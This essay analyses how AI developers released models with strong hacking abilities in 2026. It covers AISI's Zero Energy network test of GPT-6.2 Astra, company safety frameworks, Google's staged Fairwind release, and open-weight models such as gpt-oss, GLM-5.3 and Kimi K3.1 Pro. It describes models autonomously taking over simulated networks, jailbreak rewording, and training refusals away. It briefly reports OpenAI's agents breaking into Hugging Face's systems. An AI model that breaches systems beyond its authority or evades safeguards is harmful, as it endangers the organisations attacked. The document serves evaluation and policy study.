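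The programme was for organisations that Anthropic's Project Glasswing had mostly left out at first, and it offered help as well as a model. That is an improvement, since a small water company may not know what to do with a list of flaws. But six months is a short time to change how such a company manages its systems. Once the subsidy ends, the company will have to pay for the tools or stop using them, so the programme could also bring OpenAI new customers.

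### GPT-6.2 Astra and the Zero Energy test

In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it also rated Critical. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the system card of 17 November gives the same rating to the other GPT-6.2 model, which is from OpenAI's cheaper Sol line. The ability that had delayed OpenAI's best model in August was therefore available in a less expensive one by November. OpenAI limited a version with fewer refusals to approved security users in Daybreak, whom it continued to monitor.

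AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before the model's release, and published the results on 1 December. The test used Zero Energy, a fictional company's simulated network. The company does sensitive commercial research. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had helped review the design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had stronger defences than the company network Mythos Preview completed in April and, unlike that one, no deliberately built way in.

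Each model started with a connection to the network but no login details. Its only instruction was to gain administrative control of the systems in the company's research division. It had no human help.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

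An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Some headlines cited GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and a few compared that time with the five months AISI had spent building the network. Thesis9 rightly objects that building a test and passing it are different tasks, and nobody measured how long human attackers would need.

Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as about 78%. How the models attacked was perhaps more surprising than the score. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the systems, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks.

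Some conditions of the test also made the task easier. AISI had switched off the models' hacking safeguards. The network had automatic protection, but no security team was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had also mistakenly set up the network so that the models could reach protected internal systems from the start. In effect, they began like an attacker who already has a foothold inside the company, so the test provides little evidence of whether they could have broken in from outside.

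Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists further limits from the technical report. AISI had turned off one of Windows's security features because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked patches released from September onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most real organisations depend on. It also had no real users, whose mistakes can help an attacker, and none of the old, half-forgotten equipment that accumulates in real companies.

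Other conditions may have held the models back. They had no internet access, and they might have done better with a bigger budget, better supporting software or guidance from a skilled person. Sol might also have succeeded with more time or different instructions. AISI therefore described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". It plans separate tests starting outside the network and from a foothold inside it, which should show how much its mistake helped the models.

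Even with these limits, the test changes which term matters most in the earlier expression for expected harm. If an attacker already has a foothold in a network like this one and nobody is watching, p, the chance of success, is high. A typical attack costs $168, which would deter few attackers. The risk then depends largely on N, the number of people who can use the model without its safeguards, whether through approved access, a good jailbreak or stolen weights. OpenAI had encrypted its stored copies of Astra and tightened access to them, and these protections against theft would have been worthwhile even if it had never released the model.

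AISI didn't test whether an alert security team would have caught the models, and a 15-hour run gives such a team time to notice. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their resilience. That is good advice whatever OpenAI does with its own models, because AISI expects to test other developers' models on the same network.

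### A company as judge of its own threshold

OpenAI wrote the Critical threshold, chose most of the tests, and decided that Astra had crossed it and that the safeguards were good enough. It also stood to earn money from the release. Under the framework, outside tests happen if OpenAI thinks a release warrants them and suitable testers are available, and the company may summarise or redact what it publishes.

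OpenAI responds that it separates the advisers who make recommendations from the leaders who decide, publishes its reasoning and brings in outside experts. In August it promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test Astra's abilities. But the advisers and leaders all work for OpenAI, and the leaders can overrule the advisers.

The outside evidence mostly supports OpenAI's rating. Irregular measured a large improvement, and AISI concluded that both Astra models could devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. That ability is the second part of the threshold, and OpenAI's September evidence had mainly addressed the first. A company that wanted to avoid its own rules would have had more reason to rate Astra too low than too high. Two separate testers found that the abilities were real, though the label could also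 serve as advertising, as critics said of Anthropic's warnings about Mythos Preview.

The decision to release is harder to check. When The Guardian asked about the Zero Energy result, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-launch version, and that GPT-6.2 Astra was then released with tighter safeguards on risky security help and extra vetting for people who wanted more access. That is a fair point about what the public can do with the model. But *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report, covers only models with those safeguards disabled, so it can't show whether they work.

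The timing also limited what outsiders could contribute. The UK's AISI published its results two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's system card and almost three months after GPT-6 Astra went on sale. If it had found a reason to delay either model, the public would have learned of it too late. To contribute more, an independent tester would need to attack all the safeguards before launch, against a pass mark OpenAI had already published. Such testing is practical, since AISI tried to break the safeguards of ChatGPT agent and Fable 5 before their release, though neither test had a public pass mark.

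OpenAI may also relax its safeguards in a field where another developer has released a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker protection. It must first confirm what the other developer has done, announce the change and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must remain more protective than that developer. This marginal-risk argument has some force, but OpenAI would again make the judgement itself, when a competitor's less restricted product gave it a commercial reason to decide that the extra risk was small.

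## Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon: release by group of users

On 30 September 2026 Google announced its new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, and gave selected cybersecurity defenders access first. Developers, businesses and consumers got access 13 days later. Google released its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, in the same order, also over 13 days. Google planned from the start to give defenders a short period of early access, whereas Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview with no plan to sell it to the public, and OpenAI had delayed Astra after worrying test results.

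### Critical and tracked levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around critical capability levels. Google sets these by identifying the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need to do so. Version 3.1, published ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, added tracked capability levels for harm that is significant but not severe.

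| Field | Tracked level | Critical level | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | Helps the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Hacking | None | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
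| Manipulation (exploratory) | None | Can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| AI research and loss of control | Has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google can't rule out its significantly undermining human control | Has substantially sped up AI progress | 3 |
| | | Can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at similar cost | 4 |

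Unlike OpenAI, Google doesn't say how many deaths or how much damage count as severe, so it has a lot of room for judgement.

The security levels follow a scale from the research organisation RAND for protecting weights against theft. Google added level 2+ to protect against insiders and well-resourced groups other than states. It accepts that states might want to steal a model that is very good at hacking, but it expects automated defence and social adaptation to limit the damage, and thinks stronger protection probably isn't worth the harm to innovation. Its actual security may exceed these minimums. Theft is still a weak point in any plan that relies on choosing users carefully, because anyone who steals the weights can use the model without being vetted.

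Google normally tests how close a new model is to each critical level before first releasing it externally. It also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, to allow for progress before the next full assessment. When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google examines it more closely and makes a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards. But if Google decides the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may raise the alert threshold instead. Anthropic's 2025 policy, with its "cannot rule out" rule, was stricter on this point. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, had already reached the alert threshold for hacking but not the critical level.

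Once a model reaches a tracked or critical level for misuse, Google must develop safeguards, try to break them and estimate the remaining risk before releasing the model outside the company. A critical level also requires a safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable. Google leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which it doesn't identify. The rule on misuse safeguards doesn't apply to Google's staff, whereas OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model. Google does require an assessment of risky internal uses when the danger is that the model might escape control.

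The framework makes it easier to release a model to a small group first. When Google estimates the remaining risk, it can consider the size of the release, which corresponds to N in the earlier expression for expected harm. It can also compare its model with others already on the market and conclude that the marginal risk is low. Under a footnote, Google may skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its governance function accepts the risk. This applies even to a model that has reached a critical level, though Google then needs a safety case.

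That is reasonable for ten testers whom Google knows well, but harder to justify for a large programme. If 650 organisations each gave a model to 20 employees, 13,000 people would have it, and they would no longer be "a small number of trusted testers".

### The Fairwind Program

Google had been restricting specialised hacking models since the summer. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* describes the first, which Google announced on 21 July for governments and trusted partners. Google did not publish its criteria for selecting them. It was already using the model on its own code, including Chrome, Android and YouTube.

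On 2 September Google turned this arrangement into a trusted-access scheme called the Fairwind Program, which launched with a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, and more than 650 partners worldwide. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) lists the groups Google put first: governments and national cyber authorities; operators of critical infrastructure such as healthcare, telecommunications, energy and finance; and companies whose software many others depend on. Flynn, Google's vice president for security and privacy, argues that early access gives these defenders an "adaptation window" before attackers can exploit the same abilities.

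Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets out the conditions for access. Google checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. Partners may give access only to their internal teams for cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing, and must track which employees use the model and how. Each user must log in individually, with a second form of identification that resists phishing. Partners can simulate authorised attacks, take software apart to see how it works, and analyse malicious programs, but only for defence or academic research. They can't share or resell access.

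These rules address misuse by individuals within vetted organisations, such as a dishonest analyst at a vetted bank. They deter misuse better than they prevent it, because individual logins let investigators trace misuse to a person but don't stop that person from copying a working exploit out of the system.

Google is much less specific about who qualifies. It promises to reply to "eligible partners who meet our criteria" and tells applicants to contact their Google Cloud account team, or gives them a link to instructions for starting with Google Cloud if they aren't customers. Fairwind's partners include government agencies and security firms, so the programme isn't simply a reward for buying cloud services, but a hospital that uses a competitor's cloud must take an extra step. The programme is therefore a sales channel as well as a safety measure, and outsiders can't easily tell how much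 each purpose influences who gets in.

Fairwind addresses the problem that slowed Project Glasswing, where Anthropic's model found flaws much faster than people fixed them. Partners can run Google's model inside CodeMender, an agent that looks for flaws, checks that they are real, and writes and tests repairs. Flynn says it produces ready-to-use patches in minutes instead of weeks. Google also offers CodeMender with its publicly available models to any Google Cloud customer, so organisations outside Fairwind can get some of the same help.

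Organisations with few security staff may get more useful help from people. Flynn reports that Google's charitable arm has provided $36 million for 35 clinics that give free, hands-on security support to more than 1,250 US hospitals, school districts and local utilities.

### From defenders to everyone else

Google first gave Argon to a select group of Fairwind defenders, without the model's safeguards against hacking, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. Google said Argon had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. Because Argon was a general-purpose model, a long restriction would have hurt Google more than restricting a specialised hacking tool.

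*Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Google planned to widen access first to paying developers and subscribers to AI Ultra, its top consumer plan. Google had not set a date for general release.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who got access |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September | Argon | Selected defenders in Fairwind |
| 13 October | Argon | Developers, businesses, scientists and consumers |
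| 28 October | Carbon | A subset of cyber defenders, with more Fairwind partners to follow |
| 10 November | Carbon | AI Ultra subscribers, paying developers and businesses |

On 13 October Google announced that Argon was available "for everyone", though *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes the recipients more narrowly as developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

The two stages need different safety arguments. In the first stage, the model ran without safeguards against hacking, so Google had to rely on choosing the users well and watching what they did. It could not vet the general public, so the second stage depended on the safeguards. Good behaviour by a few hundred security teams is weak evidence that those safeguards work, because the teams used the model without them.

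### The safety report

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is dated October, so it came out after the first defenders had the model. The delay mattered little to them because they could question Google directly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced Google's approach to the public on 13 October, the day of the wider release, so outside experts had no time to study the approach and object beforehand.

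The report runs to more than 90 pages and follows the framework's fields. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it assesses Argon against both the tracked and the critical level and considers whether the model recognised that it was being tested or deliberately performed badly. For hacking, it assesses only the critical level because the framework has no tracked level for hacking. The sections on weapons, hacking and manipulation each include tests by independent outsiders.

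Google found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. It found that some parts of the work are becoming automated but that people remain involved. Google was judging its own laboratory, which it knows much better than any outside tester does, but it also has a stake in the answer.

Google evaluated the safeguards' coverage separately from their resistance to jailbreaks. Suppose, for example, that a filter blocks 98 of 100 plainly worded requests for attack code, and rewording gets 30 of those 98 past it. Its coverage is 98%, but it stops only 68% of the requests once people try to evade it. Good coverage protects against careless or impulsive misuse, but a determined criminal will try rewording blocked requests.

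The report also rates how severe each jailbreak is, which improves on counting successes because a jailbreak that reveals one harmless fact matters far less than one that unlocks complete attacks. The lack of an agreed severity scale had helped cause the dispute over Fable 5 in June. Google's scale doesn't set a threshold for delaying a release, so each developer could still choose a different one.

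### Carbon's limited release

Google announced Carbon on 28 October, 15 days after opening Argon to the public. In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) called it Google's strongest model. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* reports that Google was taking part in the US government's voluntary pre-release testing, which followed the June executive order, and that Google promised developers, businesses and consumers access "as soon as possible".

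Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, gave Carbon 59 points on its Intelligence Index, according to TrustList. Most people had to wait almost two weeks to try the model themselves.

Google published its own security scores, including 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, 71.0% on CWE-bench and 54.8% on ExploitGym. It ran these tests without safeguards, so the scores indicate what a vetted defender could do with Carbon, or what an attacker could do after a complete jailbreak, but not what an ordinary customer would get. Google also reported that no attack succeeded on a test of indirect prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material the model reads. That test measures whether outsiders can hijack the model while it works for an honest user, not whether a dishonest user can get it to write an exploit.

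Google widened access on 10 November, on terms reported by Keverenge (2026) in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*. AI Ultra starts at $100 a month in the United States. To use Carbon in Google's search engine, subscribers had to be at least 18, live in a supported country and accept daily limits. Developers paid $2 per million tokens sent and $10 per million received, and both prices were due to double on 1 December.

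Nobody outside Google can check whether it met the condition "as soon as possible". Google might have been waiting for government testers, its own safeguards or enough computing power. On 23 November, almost two weeks after the wider release, Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, its public list of summaries of how it built and tested its models, had an entry for Argon but none for Carbon. Google may have published Carbon's assessment elsewhere.

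### What defenders can do in 13 days

Thirteen days is much shorter than the 8 to 14 months that Anthropic's forecast implied for defenders using Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported in May that patching a serious flaw takes about two weeks on average. At that pace, a defender who found and confirmed a flaw on the first day would get the patch about a day after Google opened the model to others. Open-source maintainers fixed about 100 flaws a month between May and November, and at that rate they would fix about 43 in thirteen days.

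A company that runs its own website or cloud service can find a flaw, write a patch and install it everywhere within a day. But if the maker of the hospital software needs 14 days to produce a patch and the average hospital takes another 30 to install it, hospitals would be exposed for an average of 44 days. CodeMender could shorten only the first 14.

The defenders' advantage can continue after general release. If the public version's safeguards hold, attackers still can't use the model's full hacking ability, while vetted defenders can. The head start then lasts until somebody finds an effective jailbreak, steals the weights or gets a comparable model elsewhere. The quality of the safeguards therefore matters far more than whether the public waits two weeks or four.

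The head start could also be shorter than 13 days. OpenAI had put GPT-6 Astra on general sale 27 days before Google announced Argon. An attacker who could get past Astra's safeguards already had a very capable hacking model, so holding back Argon would have made little difference to them. Google's framework allows for this comparison. Astra's earlier release is a fair reason for not waiting longer, but it also weakens the claim that the first two weeks protected anyone.

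A short queue may be more useful for testing the product. A few hundred experienced users can report strange behaviour and show Google what legitimate security work looks like, which should help it avoid blocking that work later. Those are good reasons for a staged release even if defenders fix little in the meantime.

### Safety reasons and product reasons

Safety concerns best explain why Google gave defenders access first. In September, it had named the same priority groups, restricted them to defensive work and given them abilities that it blocked for others. The arrangement also brought publicity and tied large customers more closely to Google Cloud, but a company interested only in sales would probably not have kept its best general model from most of its paying customers.

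It is harder to find a safety reason for giving AI Ultra subscribers access before people on cheaper plans. Charging for access reduces the number of users and may help Google identify someone who breaks the rules. But $100 a month won't deter a serious criminal, and it will exclude many students and volunteer maintainers. Limited computing power and the wish to sell expensive subscriptions are more plausible explanations, especially as Google set daily limits on use. The introductory price also suggests that Google wanted to win customers quickly.

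The timing also looks more like a launch calendar than a wait for a particular result. Both models went to defenders on a Wednesday and to a much wider group on a Tuesday 13 days later. With only two cases, this could be a coincidence, and a fixed period isn't necessarily careless if Google finishes its checks within it. Google could remove the doubt by announcing in advance what has to happen before the next group gets access, for example that outside testers must fail to find a universal jailbreak in a set number of hours, or that partners must have patched a given share of the critical flaws they found.

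## Open-weight models, from gpt-oss to Kimi K3.1 Pro

If Google had found a serious problem with Gemini 4 Carbon after 10 November, it could have withdrawn its customers' access to the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't do this, so it has to estimate the harm before release, including the harm from every altered version that other people might make later. OpenAI attempted such an estimate in August 2025, when it published the weights of gpt-oss, nearly six years after it finished releasing GPT-2.

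### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse dangerous requests. Developers of earlier open-weight models had reported refusal rates as evidence of safety, but Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that these rates describe only the model as released. Users can train the refusals away, and "uncensored" versions of many open models already circulate.

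Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI therefore tried to make the larger of the two gpt-oss models as dangerous as they could, and tested the result. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They gave one copy extra training in biology and in using a web browser, and trained another on 264 hacking puzzles. They also made sure that refusals wouldn't limit the copies' performance.

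They compared these copies with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High under its Preparedness Framework. In biology, they also compared the copies with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Worst-case gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on one, worse on three | Generally the best, mostly by small margins |
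| Four biology tests by the non-profit SecureBio | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated networks | Both failed every time without hints | Not compared |

The extra training helped in biology, partly because the model no longer refused, although it was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The training hardly helped in hacking. The model failed there mostly because it wasted time, misused tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon, and training on more hacking puzzles didn't fix these problems. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little, but not significantly, to what open models could already do in biology. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the model.

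This was a much better test than counting refusals. It was also cautious in one respect, because OpenAI didn't give the rival open models such training and so probably underestimated them. But Wallace and colleagues admit that their training data was limited, their tools were simple and most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. The comparison with o3 also left little room for error in biology. The worst-case gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests, and OpenAI's models had come close to High even before ChatGPT agent, which the company treated as High in July 2025.

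### Marginal risk, step by step

OpenAI relied more on comparison with existing models than it had in earlier releases because it could do so little once the weights were out. This comparison was a judgement of marginal risk, which *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) divides into six steps. One of the paper's examples is the use of AI to find software flaws automatically.

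1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and how. In this example, attackers ranging from lone hackers to governments use a model to look for flaws.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models. Attackers had automated tools for finding flaws long before language models.
3. Describe the existing defences. Companies protect their systems in layers, scan their own software and pay outsiders who report flaws.
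4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had succeeded in automating the search with one.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. They can run the same models on their own code.
6. State the assumptions. The analysis assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models won't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

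Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low in this case. The same steps led them to the opposite conclusion for fake sexual images of real people, because open image generators had made such pictures much easier for amateurs to produce, people had already been harmed, and no good defence existed. They also checked seven published studies of misuse against the framework and found six incomplete. They judged that none of the six was enough by itself to show that open models increased the risk, but did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

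The sixth step has turned out to be the most useful because it sets out in advance what would overturn the conclusion about hacking. By the autumn of 2026, models had become far better at exploiting flaws, and maintainers couldn't keep up with the reports. Someone repeating the analysis today would have to start again from the fourth step.

Kapoor and colleagues don't offer the framework as a complete rule for deciding on a release. It doesn't weigh the benefits, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet. A further problem appears when developers apply it one after another. Let m₁ be the expected yearly harm that the first release adds to what was there before, m₂ the harm that the second adds to that, and so on. After n releases, the total increase is

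m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ

Suppose every developer may publish a model if it adds less than $50 million a year in harm. Twelve releases that each add $40 million would all comply, but together they would add $480 million a year. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 had the same weakness, but one company was responsible for all four steps. With open-weight models, a different company may take each step, and each company can truthfully say that its own model added little.

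Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could raise abilities to High or Critical without any one of them making a clear jump, and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. A developer could do so by fixing the baseline at a certain date. OpenAI already does something similar when it decides which dangers to track, since it counts only harm that people couldn't have caused with the tools of 2021. A developer could also set an absolute limit above which it won't publish weights, whatever others have done. Companies are reluctant to adopt such a limit alone because they would lose customers, and it would achieve little if a competitor published an equivalent model the next month.

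### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Refusals are easy to remove because the model still has the underlying knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from learning it in the first place. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove documents about topics related to biological weapons. A keyword list flagged 8% to 9% of documents, and the strictest filter removed them all. A milder filter used a classifier to restore flagged documents judged harmless, but only in the data for the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

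The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On one of two tests of the missing knowledge, they scored no better than chance. Further training can usually undo other safeguards within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models resisted relearning the missing knowledge for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text.

However, the filtered models did well on the same kind of question when they were given a passage containing the answer. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, helped against this, but no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood both retraining and supplied passages. They add that a person who can find the right document may not need the model much. That is true of looking up a fact, but less so of a long project in which the model reads fifty papers and plans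 the next step.

This weakness could be useful to a developer that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving everybody the filtered model and letting only trusted users connect it to a database of the missing material. Jailbreaking the public version would then reveal little of that material.

The experiment used small models and mainly measured factual knowledge, so it doesn't show how well filtering would work on frontier models. Partial filtering seems to do little. OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half when it trained gpt-oss, yet Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the cut.

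Filtering should also work better for biology than for hacking. Handling a particular pathogen depends on knowing specific facts, which a developer can leave out of the training data. Hacking depends heavily on reading code, using tools and persevering, and no developer wants to remove those skills from a product it sells to programmers. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI cut hacking data before releasing the weights of its best model. Moonshot also said that the model rivalled the top American ones at coding. The UK's AISI later found that the model could attack simulated company networks about as well as Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos 5. Kimi K3.1 Pro might have been even more dangerous without the cut, but it was still good at hacking.

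### GLM-5.3 and a delay of two weeks

Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners got access in controlled environments while Z.ai tested and strengthened its safeguards. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people used or modified the model once it released the weights.

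Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws, but the model's skill at exploiting them grew even more, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out. On CyberGym, the score for reproducing known flaws rose from 77.2% for GLM-5.2 to 84.5%, slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, the score for building exploits rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, still well below Sol's 76.5%. Z.ai writes in *GLM-5.3*, its description of the model, that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected".

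The two GLM models share the same base, so all of the improvement came from further training. In June, anyone judging GLM-5.2 by OpenAI's method would have had to guess how much further training could add. OpenAI's own specialists had added almost nothing to gpt-oss's hacking ability, while Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's exploit score within about two months. The result of a worst-case test depends on the skill of the people trying to produce the worst case. Most attackers lack Z.ai's staff and computing power, but some governments don't.

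Google also held Argon and Carbon back from the public for about two weeks, but its safeguards stayed in place afterwards. With open weights, the defenders' head start ends on the day of publication. At the pace of patching that Anthropic had seen, Z.ai's partners could have fixed only a few urgent problems in their own systems by then. Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, did not have strong safeguards either. It refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

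On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, and its own agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems a few weeks earlier. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate that breach because, Axios reports, the safeguards on American frontier models blocked its requests.

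### How long a restriction lasts

The protection from restricting a closed model lasts roughly until open-weight models catch up, unless a jailbreak or theft ends it sooner. Several groups have tried to measure how long that takes.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) uses this index for hacking, and *Open-weight models* summarises Epoch AI's own estimate for general ability. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) makes a similar calculation from Artificial Analysis's benchmark scores.

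| Estimate | Ability | How far open-weight models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

The measured gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the test. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched on short tasks a closed model four months older, but on long attacks it got only as far as one almost seven months older. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how models perform outside benchmarks.

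Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If Lee and Barry's gap of six to seven months held, an open-weight model would match its ability between 7 October and 7 November. AISI's range would put that date between 7 August and 7 November. These dates are illustrations, and neither group offered them as forecasts. AISI warned that a gap measured on earlier models doesn't show whether open models could repeat Mythos Preview's unusually large jump.

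In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 exploit-building tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published by NIST, the US standards agency, reports that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, an attack that lets the intruder run any code on the target. The strongest closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. In August, GLM-5.3 scored higher than Mythos Preview's 83% on CyberGym, although each developer ran the test its own way. GLM-5.3 was still far behind Sol at building exploits, a skill in which OpenAI had described Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview.

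Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi was the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level on three new simulated networks, which had stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones, including real-time antivirus software. On one of the new networks, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) adds that each successful attack cost about $42 and that AISI didn't need a jailbreak, because the model didn't refuse any requests.

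So an open-weight model had probably caught up with Mythos Preview by November, seven months after Anthropic restricted its release. This is uncertain because AISI compared Kimi with Mythos 5, the June successor, and because ten attempts are too few to rank models that succeed only two or three times. The result also concerns attacks on networks, and Kimi may still be worse at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected software.

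Defenders therefore got less than the 8 to 14 months that Anthropic's June forecast had implied. By then, open-source maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Attackers don't necessarily know about the rest, but they can now look for them with a model that nobody monitors.

The newest closed models are still ahead. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, took over AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy, in every attempt, while neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 completed it. If the same lag applies to Astra, an open-weight equivalent would arrive around May or June 2027.

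### Would an open-weight Mythos have been a disaster?

As early as June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that restricting such models no longer mattered because open ones had nearly caught up. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) had just urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. The agencies' advice was sound, but Uren's conclusion was premature. Kimi K3 failed all 41 tasks a month later, and five months gives companies useful time to patch.

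In early October, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April. He thought security incidents would have increased, but by accelerating an existing trend. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month, and little had visibly changed.

Within weeks, researchers disclosed several critical flaws, including one in the programming language PHP, and people began talking about a "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) largely stands by the claim, though Lambert is "nervous about it". He concedes that "fine" understates the expense and hard work ahead for anyone who hadn't expected a turbulent period.

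Both the quiet month and the bad one are weak evidence about the danger of open weights. GLM-5.3 was considerably worse than the Mythos models at building exploits, so its harmless first weeks tell us little about what attackers would have done with Mythos Preview. Attackers also need time to adopt a tool, and those who succeed don't announce it. As for the bad month, The Next Web reported that researchers found the PHP flaws with models from OpenAI and Google, so that discovery can't be blamed on open weights. Axios mentions an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents, but such agents can also run on closed models.

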